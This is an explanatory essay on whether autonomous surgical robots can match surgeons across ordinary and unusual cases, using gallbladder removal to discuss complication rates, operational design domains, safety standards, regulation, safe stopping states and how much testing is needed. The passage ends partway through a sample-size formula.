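# Whether robots can handle the full range of situations that skilled practitioners do

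## What skilled practitioners handle and what it would mean to match them

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, decides what to do and does it, without a person steering each movement. A few such machines already reshape corneas with lasers, mill bone for artificial joints, or drive taxis through some cities, all jobs that trained practitioners would otherwise do. Practitioners spend most of their time on ordinary cases, and a machine may handle those very well. Much of the doubt about autonomous robots concerns the unusual cases that practitioners also meet, such as a patient with odd anatomy or a street unlike any other.

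Surgery illustrates how wide the range is, because surgeons have counted the situations they encounter. One example is the removal of the gallbladder, a small sac under the liver that stores bile and often forms stones. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Abdallah, Sedky and Sedky, 2025) puts the number of these operations in the United States at 300,000 to 750,000 a year.

### The ordinary case

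In the laparoscopic (keyhole) version, the surgeon works through small cuts in the belly with long instruments and a camera. The cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body. The surgeon clears the fat around them, closes both with clips, cuts them and peels the gallbladder off the liver. In an easy case, the gallbladder is floppy and its stalk is thin and clear. Abdallah and colleagues expect a surgeon without specialist liver training to finish such a case within 90 minutes.

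The common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, lies close to the cystic duct and can look like it. A surgeon who clips and cuts the common bile duct by mistake causes a bile duct injury. Patients with this injury often need further surgery, and some die. According to Abdallah and colleagues, the main cause in 71 to 97% of cases is that the surgeon misread the anatomy, rather than clumsiness.

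Surgeons therefore follow a rule, the critical view of safety, before they cut anything. They clear the triangle between the duct and the liver, free the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and check that only two structures enter the gallbladder.

### What departs from it

Surgeons who remove gallbladders have to handle anatomy that varies between patients. *Intraoperative Variations of Cystic Artery and Duct in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Triantafyllou, Gondorf and colleagues, 2026) pooled 27 studies, with 9,618 patients, in which surgeons recorded what they saw while operating. About 86% of patients had the typical cystic artery and 89% the typical cystic duct. About 7% had two cystic arteries. In 6%, the right hepatic artery, which feeds the liver, looped into the working area, where a surgeon can mistake it for the cystic artery. In 1%, a stray duct from the right side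 of the liver ran through the same space. These estimates are uncertain because the studies' results varied widely, only five studies covered ducts, and a surgeon under pressure may not write down a subtle variant. *Anatomical variations of cystic artery, cystic duct, and gall bladder* counted variations in the artery, duct or gallbladder and found a higher figure, 31.9% of 298 patients.

Edge cases are rare situations at or beyond the limits of what a system's makers designed or trained it for. A second cystic duct would be one. None of the 27 studies found any, and Triantafyllou and colleagues cite a count of 16 cases worldwide. *Main right hepatic duct entering the cystic duct* (Abe, Ito and colleagues, 2019) describes another edge case, a 65-year-old woman in whom the main duct from the right half of the liver emptied into the cystic duct, with severe inflammation around the junction.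 *Aberrant Right Hepatic Duct Draining into the Cystic Duct* cites one series that found a right-sided duct of this kind in 1 of 4,264 patients and another that found it in 2.9% of 513. These rates differ more than a hundredfold, so nobody can say with much confidence how often a robot would encounter one.

Disease causes trouble more often than very unusual anatomy does. Inflammation swells the tissue, and scarring sticks the gallbladder to surrounding tissue until the landmarks disappear. The best data on how often this happens come from *30-day Morbidity and Mortality After Cholecystectomy for Benign Gallbladder Disease (AMBROSE)* by Wong, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025), which covered 21,706 patients in 57 countries. Surgeons graded the difficulty of each operation from 1 (easy) to 4. They gave a 3 or 4 to 28% of all operations, 16% of planned operations on patients without an earlier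 emergency admission, and 57% of emergency operations.

Patients are more likely to be harmed when an operation is difficult. Burns, Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy*, reviewed studies covering 6.5 million operations and found that acute inflammation multiplied the odds of a bile duct injury by 1.74. The review had only one study of abnormal ducts, with 1,289 patients, which found that they multiplied the odds by 16.6. That estimate is based on about eight injuries and has a confidence interval of 3 to 84.

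Bleeding can block the view within seconds. Wong and colleagues recorded it as a complication in 0.8% of patients. Equipment can also fail, as when a camera lens fogs or a clip applier jams. Wong and colleagues don't list equipment separately among the reasons for abandoning the keyhole approach, so their data don't provide a rate for equipment failure.

### What surgeons do then

Surgeons first slow down. In the "time-out" that Abdallah and colleagues describe, the surgeon stops dissecting, the assistant pulls the camera back for a wide view, and the surgeon finds a set of fixed landmarks before going on. If the ducts are still unclear, the surgeon can inject dye and take an X-ray of them. Surgeons did this in 7.0% of the patients Wong and colleagues followed, and in 13.6% of the emergencies.

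If that doesn't settle it, surgeons change the plan. They removed only part of the gallbladder in 2.0% of patients, leaving the dangerous region alone. In 3.0% they converted to open surgery through a large cut (1.5% of elective operations, 5.5% of emergencies). Nearly half of these conversions were because they were making no progress, and about a quarter were because of scar tissue. Surgeons can also call a colleague, as the American society for keyhole surgery recommends, or drain the gallbladder and stop without removing it. With the woman whose liver duct was in the wrong place, the surgeons converted to open surgery, took images, saw the duct and removed only part of the gallbladder.

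Of the 20,475 operations that began as keyhole surgery, 921 (4.5%, or about one in 22) ended in open surgery, partial removal or both. A robot that could perform only the standard operation would be unable to finish about that often, with the patient already under anaesthetic.

Patients remain at risk even when surgeons change the plan. Of the 424 patients who had a partial removal, 15 (3.5%) died within 30 days, compared with 0.4% of the whole group. Most of that gap probably reflects how sick these patients were, since surgeons had put 70% of them in the hardest grade. The evidence for the standard precautions is also less firm than one might expect. Burns and colleagues found no statistically significant drop in injuries from either the critical view of safety or routine X-rays of the ducts. Triantafyllou and colleagues cite an injury rate of only 0.09% where surgeons achieved the view,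 but surgeons achieve it more easily in easier cases, so the rate would be low even if the view did not prevent injuries.

Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, doubt that a machine can learn to make these decisions. They argue that even routine operations bring unexpected events, that surgeons rely on tacit knowledge AI may never replicate, and that driving is more predictable than surgery. They offer no measurements to support these claims. Some of what surgeons know is also explicit, and "two structures and only two" is a rule that somebody could program. It is harder to notice, through blood and swollen tissue, that the rule has not been met, and a robot could be excellent at dissection but still poor at noticing this.

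### How often practitioners fail

A human benchmark is the measured rate of success or harm among practitioners doing the same work on comparable cases. In Wong and colleagues' study of gallbladder removal, 0.2% of patients had a severe bile duct injury and another 1.3% had a bile leak. Within 30 days, 0.1% of patients died after elective surgery and 1.4% after emergency surgery. The true figures may be somewhat worse, because the hospitals reported their own data and 30 days is too short to catch every duct injury. Experience helps less than one would hope. Abdallah and colleagues cite estimates that a third to a half of surgeons in the United States and British Columbia have caused at least one major duct injury, and that about a third of injuries happen after the surgeon's 200th operation.

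The human benchmark for a robot depends on the hospital, the period and the definition of an injury. Kamarajah, Kouli and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and equity in scaling minimally invasive surgery worldwide*, compared 1,218 hospitals in 109 countries and found adjusted complication rates of 0.3% in the safest fifth and 12.1% in the riskiest. A robot with a rate of 3% would improve greatly on the riskiest hospitals but do much worse than the safest. Pucher and colleagues, cited in *Validation of the new "Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification" system*, analysed 307,788 cases and found that the rate of duct injuries fell from 0.69% in the late 1990s to 0.22% in 2010–2014. Wong and colleagues' rate is 1.5% if bile leaks count as duct injuries and 0.2% if they don't.

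### Reliability, robustness and coverage

People who say a machine "works" can mean several things. One is reliability, the probability that it does a task without failure under stated conditions. If a robot removes 1,000 uninflamed gallbladders of typical anatomy and injures the bile duct in two cases, its measured reliability is 99.8% for gallbladders like those.

Robustness is how well performance holds when conditions differ from those of design or training. In *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025) sorted the records of 737,908 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for older people, into thirds by predicted risk of complications. In keyhole gallbladder removal, the rate of bile duct injuries that needed surgical repair roughly doubled, from 0.15% in the lowest-risk third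 to 0.21% in the middle third and 0.33% in the highest. A robot whose rate rose tenfold over the same patients would be much less robust than the surgeons, even if it did well on the low-risk patients.

Coverage is the share of situations arising in practice that the system is permitted and able to handle. Engineers call a statement of the permitted conditions an operational design domain. If a regulator allowed a robot to do only elective operations of grades 1 and 2, that would have covered 42% of Wong and colleagues' patients, and even a perfectly reliable robot would have left the other 58% to surgeons. Surgeons also assign the grade from what they see once the camera is inside, so they wouldn't know before the operation started whether the robot was permitted to do it.

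### Three meanings of "match"

A claim that a robot matches surgeons could mean that it handles every case a surgeon can, that it does no more harm on average, or that it does no more harm in each class of case, inflamed gallbladders as well as floppy ones. These meanings are easy to confuse, but a system can do no more harm than surgeons on average while doing much more in one class. The invented numbers below show how.

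| Type of case | Patients | Duct injuries with surgeons | Duct injuries with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 18 (0.2%) | 9 (0.1%) |
| Difficult | 1,000 | 12 (1.2%) | 20 (2.0%) |
| All | 10,000 | 30 (0.30%) | 29 (0.29%) |

The robot causes one fewer injury in total than the surgeon, so someone who cares only about that number should slightly prefer the robot. But patients with a difficult gallbladder face a risk two-thirds higher than with the surgeon, so a patient who knows that hers is badly inflamed should ask for the surgeon.

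If the robot instead takes the ordinary cases and surgeons take the difficult ones, the total falls to 21. This division does no more harm in either class, but the robot no longer handles everything a surgeon can, and the arrangement works only if someone sorts the patients correctly. Because the difficulty may appear only partway through an operation, the robot would have to recognise it in time, and a surgeon whose skills are current would have to be available.

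Averages can also make a robot look better than it is if it treats only the easy patients. Suppose a robot operated only on the lowest-risk third of the Medicare patients and injured 0.20% of them. Its rate would be lower than the surgeons' overall injury rate of 0.23% in keyhole surgery, but higher than their rate of 0.15% on those same low-risk patients.

Mullens and colleagues compared injury rates class by class, though for robots that a surgeon steers throughout. Injury rates with the robot were 0.47%, 0.66% and 1.03% from the lowest-risk third to the highest, about three times the keyhole rate in each. The average rate was also higher with the robot. Surgeons still learning to use the robot may partly explain the difference. Kandil, Rehman and colleagues also object, in a Mayo Clinic study that the American College of Surgeons summarised in August 2026, that earlier comparisons did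 not adequately account for disease severity.

Patients seem right to demand that a robot do no more harm than a surgeon in each class of case, but this gets harder to check as the classes get smaller. Only 16 cases of a second cystic duct are known, so there is no human injury rate to compare with. The standard of handling every case a surgeon can is also hard to apply, because surgeons do not complete every operation as planned. A fair version would count a well-judged conversion or decision to stop as handling the case, for both the robot and the surgeon.

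### Levels of autonomy

How much a surgical robot does by itself is a separate matter, which the field grades on a scale. In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels, from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy). A different group, Yang, Kang and colleagues, write in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (2026) that no system has reached level 5.

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applied a scale of this kind to the 49 surgical robots found in the clearance records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for 2015 to 2023. It placed 42 robots (86%) at level 1, where the surgeon controls the machine continuously. Four (8%) were at level 2, where the robot carries out preprogrammed actions within a specific task. Three (6%) reached level 3, where the robot draws up a plan for the individual patient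 and carries it out once the surgeon has approved it. Those three mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. None of them has to find a duct in inflamed soft tissue. No robot reached level 4, where the robot does nearly everything under light supervision, or level 5. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data in their records.

Other authors apply the scale differently. Lee and colleagues put AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet, at level 2, while Khanna and colleagues put it at level 3 on the same scale. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, grade both laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at level 4, although Lee and colleagues put bone milling at level 3. Gumbs and colleagues also consider heart pacemakers to be at level 5 "in all but name". The disagreement seems to be about what should determine the level. Gumbs and colleagues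 mainly consider whether the machine, rather than the hand, cuts the tissue, even if it follows a fixed program, whereas Lee and colleagues give more weight to who makes the decisions.

On any reading, a device's autonomy level indicates little about the range of situations it can handle. A pacemaker works for years without a clinician, but it does one narrow job. A level 1 robot can be used to operate on almost any gallbladder that its surgeon can, because the surgeon still notices when something is wrong.

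## How the required range of situations is specified

Nobody can test the claim that a robot "works on real patients" until the developer specifies which patients the claim covers, which part of the operation the robot does, and how often the robot may fail. Engineers specify these things in roughly six steps, and each of the standards and laws for autonomous machines covers some of the steps.

### From a claim to requirements

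The first step is to write down the operational design domain, a concept from automated driving. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) quotes ISO 34501, a standard on testing automated vehicles, which defines the domain by conditions such as weather, place, time of day and the features a road must have or lack. A surgical version would list the patient's disease and anatomy, the equipment and the people in the room. Somebody must be able to check each condition, so "a gallbladder wall no thicker than 4 mm on ultrasound" is suitable, but "an uncomplicated gallbladder" is not, because two surgeons can disagree about it.

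The developer then lists the hazards. Some come from breakdowns, such as a jammed clip applier, but others arise even when every part works, as when the robot mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct and clips it. Analysts look for hazards by asking what could lead to a given injury and what would follow if a given part or judgement went wrong.

For each harm, the developer sets a tolerable rate, ideally based on the human benchmark. A team can test a requirement like "as safe as a good surgeon" only after someone turns it into a number, such as "no more than 5 serious duct injuries in 10,000 operations". Showing that a robot meets so low a rate takes a great many trials.

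The fourth step is to specify how the robot will detect that it has left its domain. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which concerns laboratories where AI plans the experiments and machines run them, does this with mathematics. Let x be the state of the robot and its surroundings. Each condition gets a function h(x) that is zero or positive when the condition holds and negative when it doesn't. The safe set S contains the states in which every condition holds:

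S = {x : h₁(x) ≥ 0, h₂(x) ≥ 0, …, hₙ(x) ≥ 0}

Suppose the robot must keep its scissors at least 5 mm from the common bile duct. Then h is the distance minus 5 mm. The robot may continue at 8 mm, where h is 3 mm, but not at 4 mm, where h is −1 mm. The robot has to estimate the distance from camera images. If it mistakes the common bile duct for another duct, it can calculate an h well above zero while its blades are on the common bile duct.

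Surgical robots do little checking of this kind today. In *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) report that robots typically carry out a plan without independently verifying registration, the alignment of the robot's map with the patient's body. They cite an automatic check that failed in over 6% of cases. In the group's earlier work on spine surgery, people looking at visualisations of the alignment could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough for reliable verification.

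The fifth step is to choose a safe state, which the robot enters when it can't continue. A drone can't safely switch off in mid-air, for example. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where a drone can lose its signal. The engineers concentrated on making the drone retrace its path and land by itself.

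Finally, the developer assembles the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim depends on narrower claims that the hazard list is adequate, that the robot meets each rate inside its domain, that it detects when it has left that domain, and that the safe state works. Critics can then challenge each claim separately. The kind of evidence also matters. Another team in Farrell and colleagues' collection wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps space debris. The team's monitors detected faults it had deliberately introduced, but tests on physical hardware exposed gaps in requirements that had looked satisfied in simulation. Farrell and colleagues still consider assuring autonomous systems an unresolved problem.

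### Scenarios that nobody has thought of

A hazard list includes only the hazards somebody thought of. Carmakers ran into this problem early, because a car can cause a crash when nothing has broken, for instance by braking hard for a pedestrian printed on a billboard. Their older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, which engineers call the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.

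The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples below apply this scheme to gallbladder surgery.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: one thin duct and one artery in clear view | Area 2: the liver's artery loops into the working area and the robot may take it for the cystic artery |
| Unknown | Area 4: a new brand of camera, which happens to make no difference | Area 3: glare from an old surgical clip, seen through smoke, makes the robot "see" a closed clip where there is none |

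The Area 3 example has to be invented, because a scenario leaves that area once a developer can describe it. Developers want to make Areas 2 and 3 small. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-testing standards body ASAM, describes the aim as proving that the function behaves safely in known scenarios and showing that the likelihood of encountering unknown unsafe ones is sufficiently low.

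*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes the clauses that lead there. Developers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness (clause 7). They reduce the risk until reducing it further would cost far more than the added safety is worth (clause 8), plan how to verify the result (clause 9) and test the known scenarios (clause 10). They then look for unknown scenarios with methods such as simulation and randomised scenarios (clause 11), and software can now generate many of these scenarios automatically. Each discovery moves a scenario from Area 3 to Area 2. The developer can then improve the robot, which moves the scenario to Area 1, or exclude the scenario from the domain.

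One sign that Area 3 has become small is that new triggering conditions rarely turn up. The Good–Turing estimate, a rule from statistics, gives the chance that the next operation will reveal a new one as roughly the number of triggering conditions seen exactly once, divided by the number of operations. If six triggering conditions occurred once each in 3,000 operations, the chance is about 6 in 3,000, or 0.2%. The estimate assumes that future patients resemble past ones and that the team noticed every triggering condition when it occurred. The second assumption is optimistic, because a robot's near misses can go unnoticed.

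ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles, so developers of surgical robots can borrow its method but have no duty to follow it.

### What the medical standards ask for

ISO 14971 is the general risk management standard for medical devices. It requires a manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, decide whether the risk is acceptable, reduce it where it isn't, and keep collecting information after sale. Manufacturers should reduce risk first through safer design, then through protective measures, and last through warnings. The standard leaves the manufacturer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

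Estimating likelihood is the difficult part for a learned policy, a program that has learned from demonstrations or trial and error to turn camera images into movements. Engineers can look up how often a type of motor fails, but they have no such table for a learned policy, which may fail on an image that looks to a person just like one it handled well. ISO/TS 24971-2, a companion specification on machine learning in ISO's *Medical devices* (2026) guidance, appeared in June 2026. It adds considerations specific to machine learning but no new process or requirements, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). It also excludes devices that use large language models, so it seems not to cover some recent robot policies that build on such models.

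Surgical robots have their own standard, IEC 80601-2-77 (2019), in the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical electrical equipment* series. It adds two items of "essential performance" to the usual electrical and mechanical safety rules. A loss of quality in information essential to the surgery, such as the camera image, must not create an unacceptable risk, and neither must degraded control of the instrument's motion. The standard also defines a protective stop, which halts motion but lets the robot resume afterwards.

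The committee behind this standard assumed that a surgeon is in charge. According to the standard's introduction, regulators objected to the word "robot" because they felt it implied that the machine performed the surgery, and the committee agreed that the equipment "only assists the surgeon". The standard therefore protects the surgeon's view and control of the instrument. A robot could meet both requirements by seeing clearly and moving exactly as its software commands, and still clip the wrong duct. A revision is in draft in 2026, and the scope in IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) keeps the term "robotically assisted".

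IEC TR 60601-4-1 (2017), part of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* series, gives guidance on autonomy but sets no requirements of its own. It breaks a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it, and grades how much of each the machine does. It then directs manufacturers to what changes as the machine does more, including whether the operator knows what is going on, can detect an error and how fast they can react. The worked examples include a bone-reshaping robot and an automated defibrillator. An annex covers patients' characteristics, but none of the headings concerns training data or learned behaviour.

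UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, comes closest to covering all six steps. It deals mainly with driverless vehicles. Developers must write a safety case, get an independent assessment of it, and track indicators in service that would show if one of its claims were false. The standard also lists many topics, including machine learning, for developers to address or justify leaving out. But it does not prescribe particular tests or an acceptable level of risk, so two developers could both follow it and produce vehicles that cause harm at very different rates.

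None of these documents sets a minimum range of situations that a surgical robot must handle. That may be sensible, since a robot that harvests hair and one that operates on gallbladders need different minimums, but it leaves manufacturers and regulators to decide what each minimum should be.

### What regulators require

In the United States, a surgical robot can reach the market by three main routes. Under 510(k), the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. De Novo is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on sale. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for high-risk devices. Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 44 came through 510(k) and five through De Novo. The FDA classified all 49 as moderate-risk.

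With these robots, the surgeon handles unusual cases. According to Lee and colleagues, existing level 2 and 3 robots limit risk by having the surgeon review and decide what the machine will do automatically, but they doubt this will be enough at higher levels. They also warn of "predicate creep", in which small changes from one device to the next add up until the newest is far more complex than the first. All three level 3 robots had clinical test data, compared with 13 of the 42 at level 1. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that level 4 and 5 robots would need premarket approval. Some people also worry that such a robot would be practising medicine, which is more a matter for medical societies than for the FDA.

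Learned policies raise a further problem because developers want to retrain them after sale. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can have future changes authorised in advance, by submitting a plan that describes the changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effect on risk. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission each time, though *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require one. Retraining a robot to recognise ducts better within the same domain looks like a good candidate for such a plan. Extending its use from planned operations to inflamed emergency cases would change what the device is for, and would probably need a new submission.

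Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout their life, but sets no numerical levels. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions and can achieve robustness partly through backup or fail-safe plans.

These duties will apply to high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets that date for high-risk AI in all products that already have their own safety laws. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as certain biometric systems, the date is 2 December 2027. The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus in July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates its publication in the Official Journal to 24 July.

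MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the device industry asked unsuccessfully to meet the AI requirements through the medical device rules alone, while industrial AI won an exemption. The Omnibus removed machinery from the group of products to which the high-risk duties apply directly, but left medical devices in it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI medical device counts as high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they do for the vast majority of such devices. An autonomous surgical robot would almost certainly need this assessment and so count as high-risk.

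The European Commission may waive particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. A system on the market before August 2028 is also exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A robot with a learned policy could lose this exemption if retraining counts as a significant change.

### A worked specification: clipping and cutting

A concrete task makes a full specification easier to judge. In this example, a surgeon has obtained the critical view of safety. The robot then puts three clips on the cystic duct and three on the cystic artery, with two on the side that stays in the patient and one on the gallbladder side. It cuts each structure between the two sides and returns control to the surgeon. The specification below is illustrative, and its numbers start from surgeons' measured rates where these exist.

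| Entry condition | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|
| Adult having a planned operation | Patient's record |
| Difficulty grade 1 or 2 | Surgeon, once the camera is inside |
| Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder | Surgeon and robot, each without seeing the other's answer |
| Duct narrow enough for the clip, with room for three clips and a cut | Robot, by measurement from a stereo camera |
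| Surgeon at the table, with suction and a loaded spare clip applier | Checklist read aloud |

The exclusions rule out patients who could pass these checks but would still be dangerous to operate on. These are patients with suspected stones in the common bile duct, earlier surgery in the upper abdomen, or scarring of the liver, and patients still taking blood-thinning drugs. The robot also hands back control if it sees any tube it can't identify.

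The specification also excludes patients with a second cystic artery, because it breaks the rule of two structures. Surgeons routinely deal with double arteries, so this exclusion reduces coverage in exchange for a simpler check. Planned operations of grades 1 and 2 cover 42% of patients. Excluding double arteries lowers that to about 39%, and the other exclusions reduce it further.

During the task, the robot monitors several signals at once:

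- the number of tubes in view and its confidence in the label of each
- the distance from the jaws and blades to the common bile duct
- whether both tips of a clip show beyond the far edge of the duct before it closes
- the force on the jaws, and any gap between the movement it commanded and the movement that happened
- the share of the image that blood, smoke or fog covers
- the patient's heart rate and blood pressure

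Each signal has a limit that ends the robot's turn. The specification then caps how often things may go wrong.

| Event | Illustrative limit | Surgeons' rate used as a starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Clip or cut on a bile duct that should stay open | 5 in 10,000 operations | 0.09% where surgeons achieved the critical view |
| Bile leak from the clipped duct | 50 in 10,000 operations | 1.3% for bile leaks of all kinds |
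| Bleeding from the artery that needs repair | 30 in 10,000 operations | 0.8% for bleeding of all kinds |
| Robot continues after a condition has failed | 1 in 100 such failures | None |
| Robot stops without need | 5 in 100 operations | None |

The first limit is stricter than the surgeons' 0.09% because some of the injuries in that figure happen during dissection, before the robot's part begins. The last limit matters because a robot that often stops unnecessarily is of little use, and its users may learn to ignore its warnings.

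The limits also depend on one another. Let e be the share of operations that leave the domain during the task, m the chance that the robot misses this, b the chance of a duct injury after a miss, and a the injury rate inside the domain. The total injury rate is

r = (1 − e) × a + e × m × b

Suppose e is 5%, m is 1% and b is 20%. Missed exits then add 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 1 injury in 10,000 operations, which leaves about 4 of the 5 allowed injuries for cases inside the domain. If the robot misses 10% of exits instead, they add 10 injuries in 10,000. That is twice the whole allowance, so a developer could not meet it by perfecting ordinary clipping alone.

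The formula also leaves out any harm in cases where the robot notices that it has left its domain, which is right only if the robot has a safe state to go to.

### Why stopping may not be safe

A slow driverless taxi in trouble can usually brake to a stop. Stopping carries some risk, and would be very dangerous on a railway crossing, but on most streets the danger doesn't grow much while the car waits. Engineers call such a move a minimal risk manoeuvre. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) bases the operational design domain for remote driving on a vehicle's ability to perform one.

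In surgery, the patient's condition can go on changing after the robot stops. Whether freezing is safe depends on the moment.

| Moment | What happens if the robot freezes | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first clip | Very little | Withdraw the instrument and keep the camera still |
| Jaws half closed on the duct | The patient's breathing pulls the duct against the jaws | Open the jaws, then withdraw |
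| All clips on, nothing cut | Very little for some minutes | Withdraw, and let the surgeon check the clips |
| Artery cut, and a clip slips off | Bleeding continues and hides the anatomy | Grip the artery and hold it until the surgeon has control |

In the last row, suppose the artery loses 50 ml of blood a minute and the surgeon needs three minutes to move the robot's arms aside and get an instrument to it. The patient loses 150 ml, which most adults tolerate. The greater danger is injury to the common bile duct, which is close by, because blood obscures the surgeon's view and a clip placed blindly to stop the bleeding can land on the duct. The robot would have stopped as designed, but the surgeon would take over a harder problem than the one the robot started with. The surgeon may also need more than three minutes, depending on how well people take over from machines they have only been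 watching.

A protective stop of the kind IEC defines suits an arm that is moving when it shouldn't, but it is less suitable when the robot is clamping a bleeding artery and has to keep squeezing. The specification must therefore state separately what happens to movement, grip and any heating current in the instrument during a stop. It must also cover power cuts, since jaws that need power to stay closed would open.

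A developer can avoid some of this by choosing the order of the steps. If the robot places every clip before it cuts anything, freezing does little harm during most of the task. The developer can also forbid the robot from starting a step unless it can reach a safe state from every point in that step. For the artery, a second arm must already hold a grasper beside the vessel before the scissors close. This rule makes the robot bigger and slower, and some operations won't have room for the extra arm.

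### Whether any list can be complete

A general objection to this approach is that nobody can list all the conditions of an open-ended task. Hodge and colleagues accept that a written domain may not capture every possible scenario, and give the example of an obstacle that is dangerous only when other obstacles are in particular places. Twenty conditions that can each be true or false produce about a million combinations, and a surgeon deals with far more than twenty conditions.

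*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) agrees that experts find it increasingly hard to write domains for complex real-world systems. It proposes deriving the domain from recorded data, which can reveal dependencies between conditions that no expert wrote down. But recorded data contain few examples of the rare conditions that cause the most concern. A few thousand recorded gallbladder operations, for example, would probably not include one patient with a second cystic duct.

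Defenders of narrow domains reply that the robot doesn't need a full list of the situations it might meet. If it acts only when every permitted condition holds and otherwise stops, it needs to recognise just those conditions. With *Safe-SDL*'s safe set, for example, the robot has to detect that some h(x) has fallen below zero, but not why.

The reply is sound if the robot can measure everything that makes a case safe, and if stopping is safe. Bone milling comes fairly close to this, because bone is rigid and a scan shows its shape beforehand. Clipping a duct is further from it, because fat can hide the stray liver duct that about 1% of patients have. The surgeon and the robot may then both count two structures, and the case would meet every entry condition. If careful dissection reveals nine in ten of these ducts, 10 patients in 10,000 would still enter the domain with a hidden one. The specification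 allows 5 duct injuries in 10,000, so the robot would fail to meet it if it injured more than half of these 10 patients.

The developer could add another entry condition, such as requiring a dye X-ray of the ducts in every patient. Few patients have one now, so hospitals would have to change their routine to use the robot. Routine X-rays also haven't clearly reduced injuries when surgeons read them, so the developer would need evidence that a robot could make better use of them.

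## What statistics say about how much testing is needed

The specification for clipping and cutting allows a robot 5 serious duct injuries in 10,000 operations. To show that a robot meets this limit, a developer has to count its failures over many operations. The developer can use statistics to calculate the minimum number of operations needed.

### Trials without a failure

The best result a trial can have is no failures at all. Let p be the chance that the robot fails in any one operation. If the operations are independent of each other, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot with a high p could still get through a short trial by luck, so statisticians ask how high p can be before that much luck becomes implausible. By convention they draw the line at 5%:

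(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value of p is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. When n is large it is close to 3/n.

| Operations without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

In one experiment, a robot succeeded in all eight of its operations on pig gallbladders, but that result can't rule out a failure rate of 31%. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.3% takes about 1,000 operations without a failure, and showing that it is below the specification's limit of 5 in 10,000 takes about 6,000.

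A single failure makes the trial longer. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.3% then takes about 1,580 operations instead of 1,000, and with two failures it takes about 2,100. Even a robot that truly fails in 0.1% of operations, a third of the limit, has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 without a failure, so a trial planned for exactly 1,000 will probably be too short.

The specification also allows the robot to miss at most 1 in 100 of the moments when it leaves its domain. Showing this takes 299 such moments with no misses. If the robot leaves its domain in 5% of operations, the developer again needs about 6,000 operations. The developer could reach 299 in fewer operations by causing these moments deliberately, but can only cause the kinds they have thought of.

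This arithmetic assumes that the patients in the trial resemble those the robot will treat later. A thousand operations without a failure on floppy gallbladders set no upper limit on the failure rate in inflamed ones. To show that a robot does no more harm than surgeons in each type of case, a trial has to include enough patients of each type. About 1% of patients have a stray duct from the right side of the liver, so a trial would need about 100,000 patients to include 1,000 who have one.

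### Comparing a robot with surgeons

It takes many more operations to show that a robot is better than surgeons, because luck affects both groups. Suppose surgeons injure the duct in 0.3% of operations (p₁) and the robot in 0.15% (p₂). The usual formula for the number of operations in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

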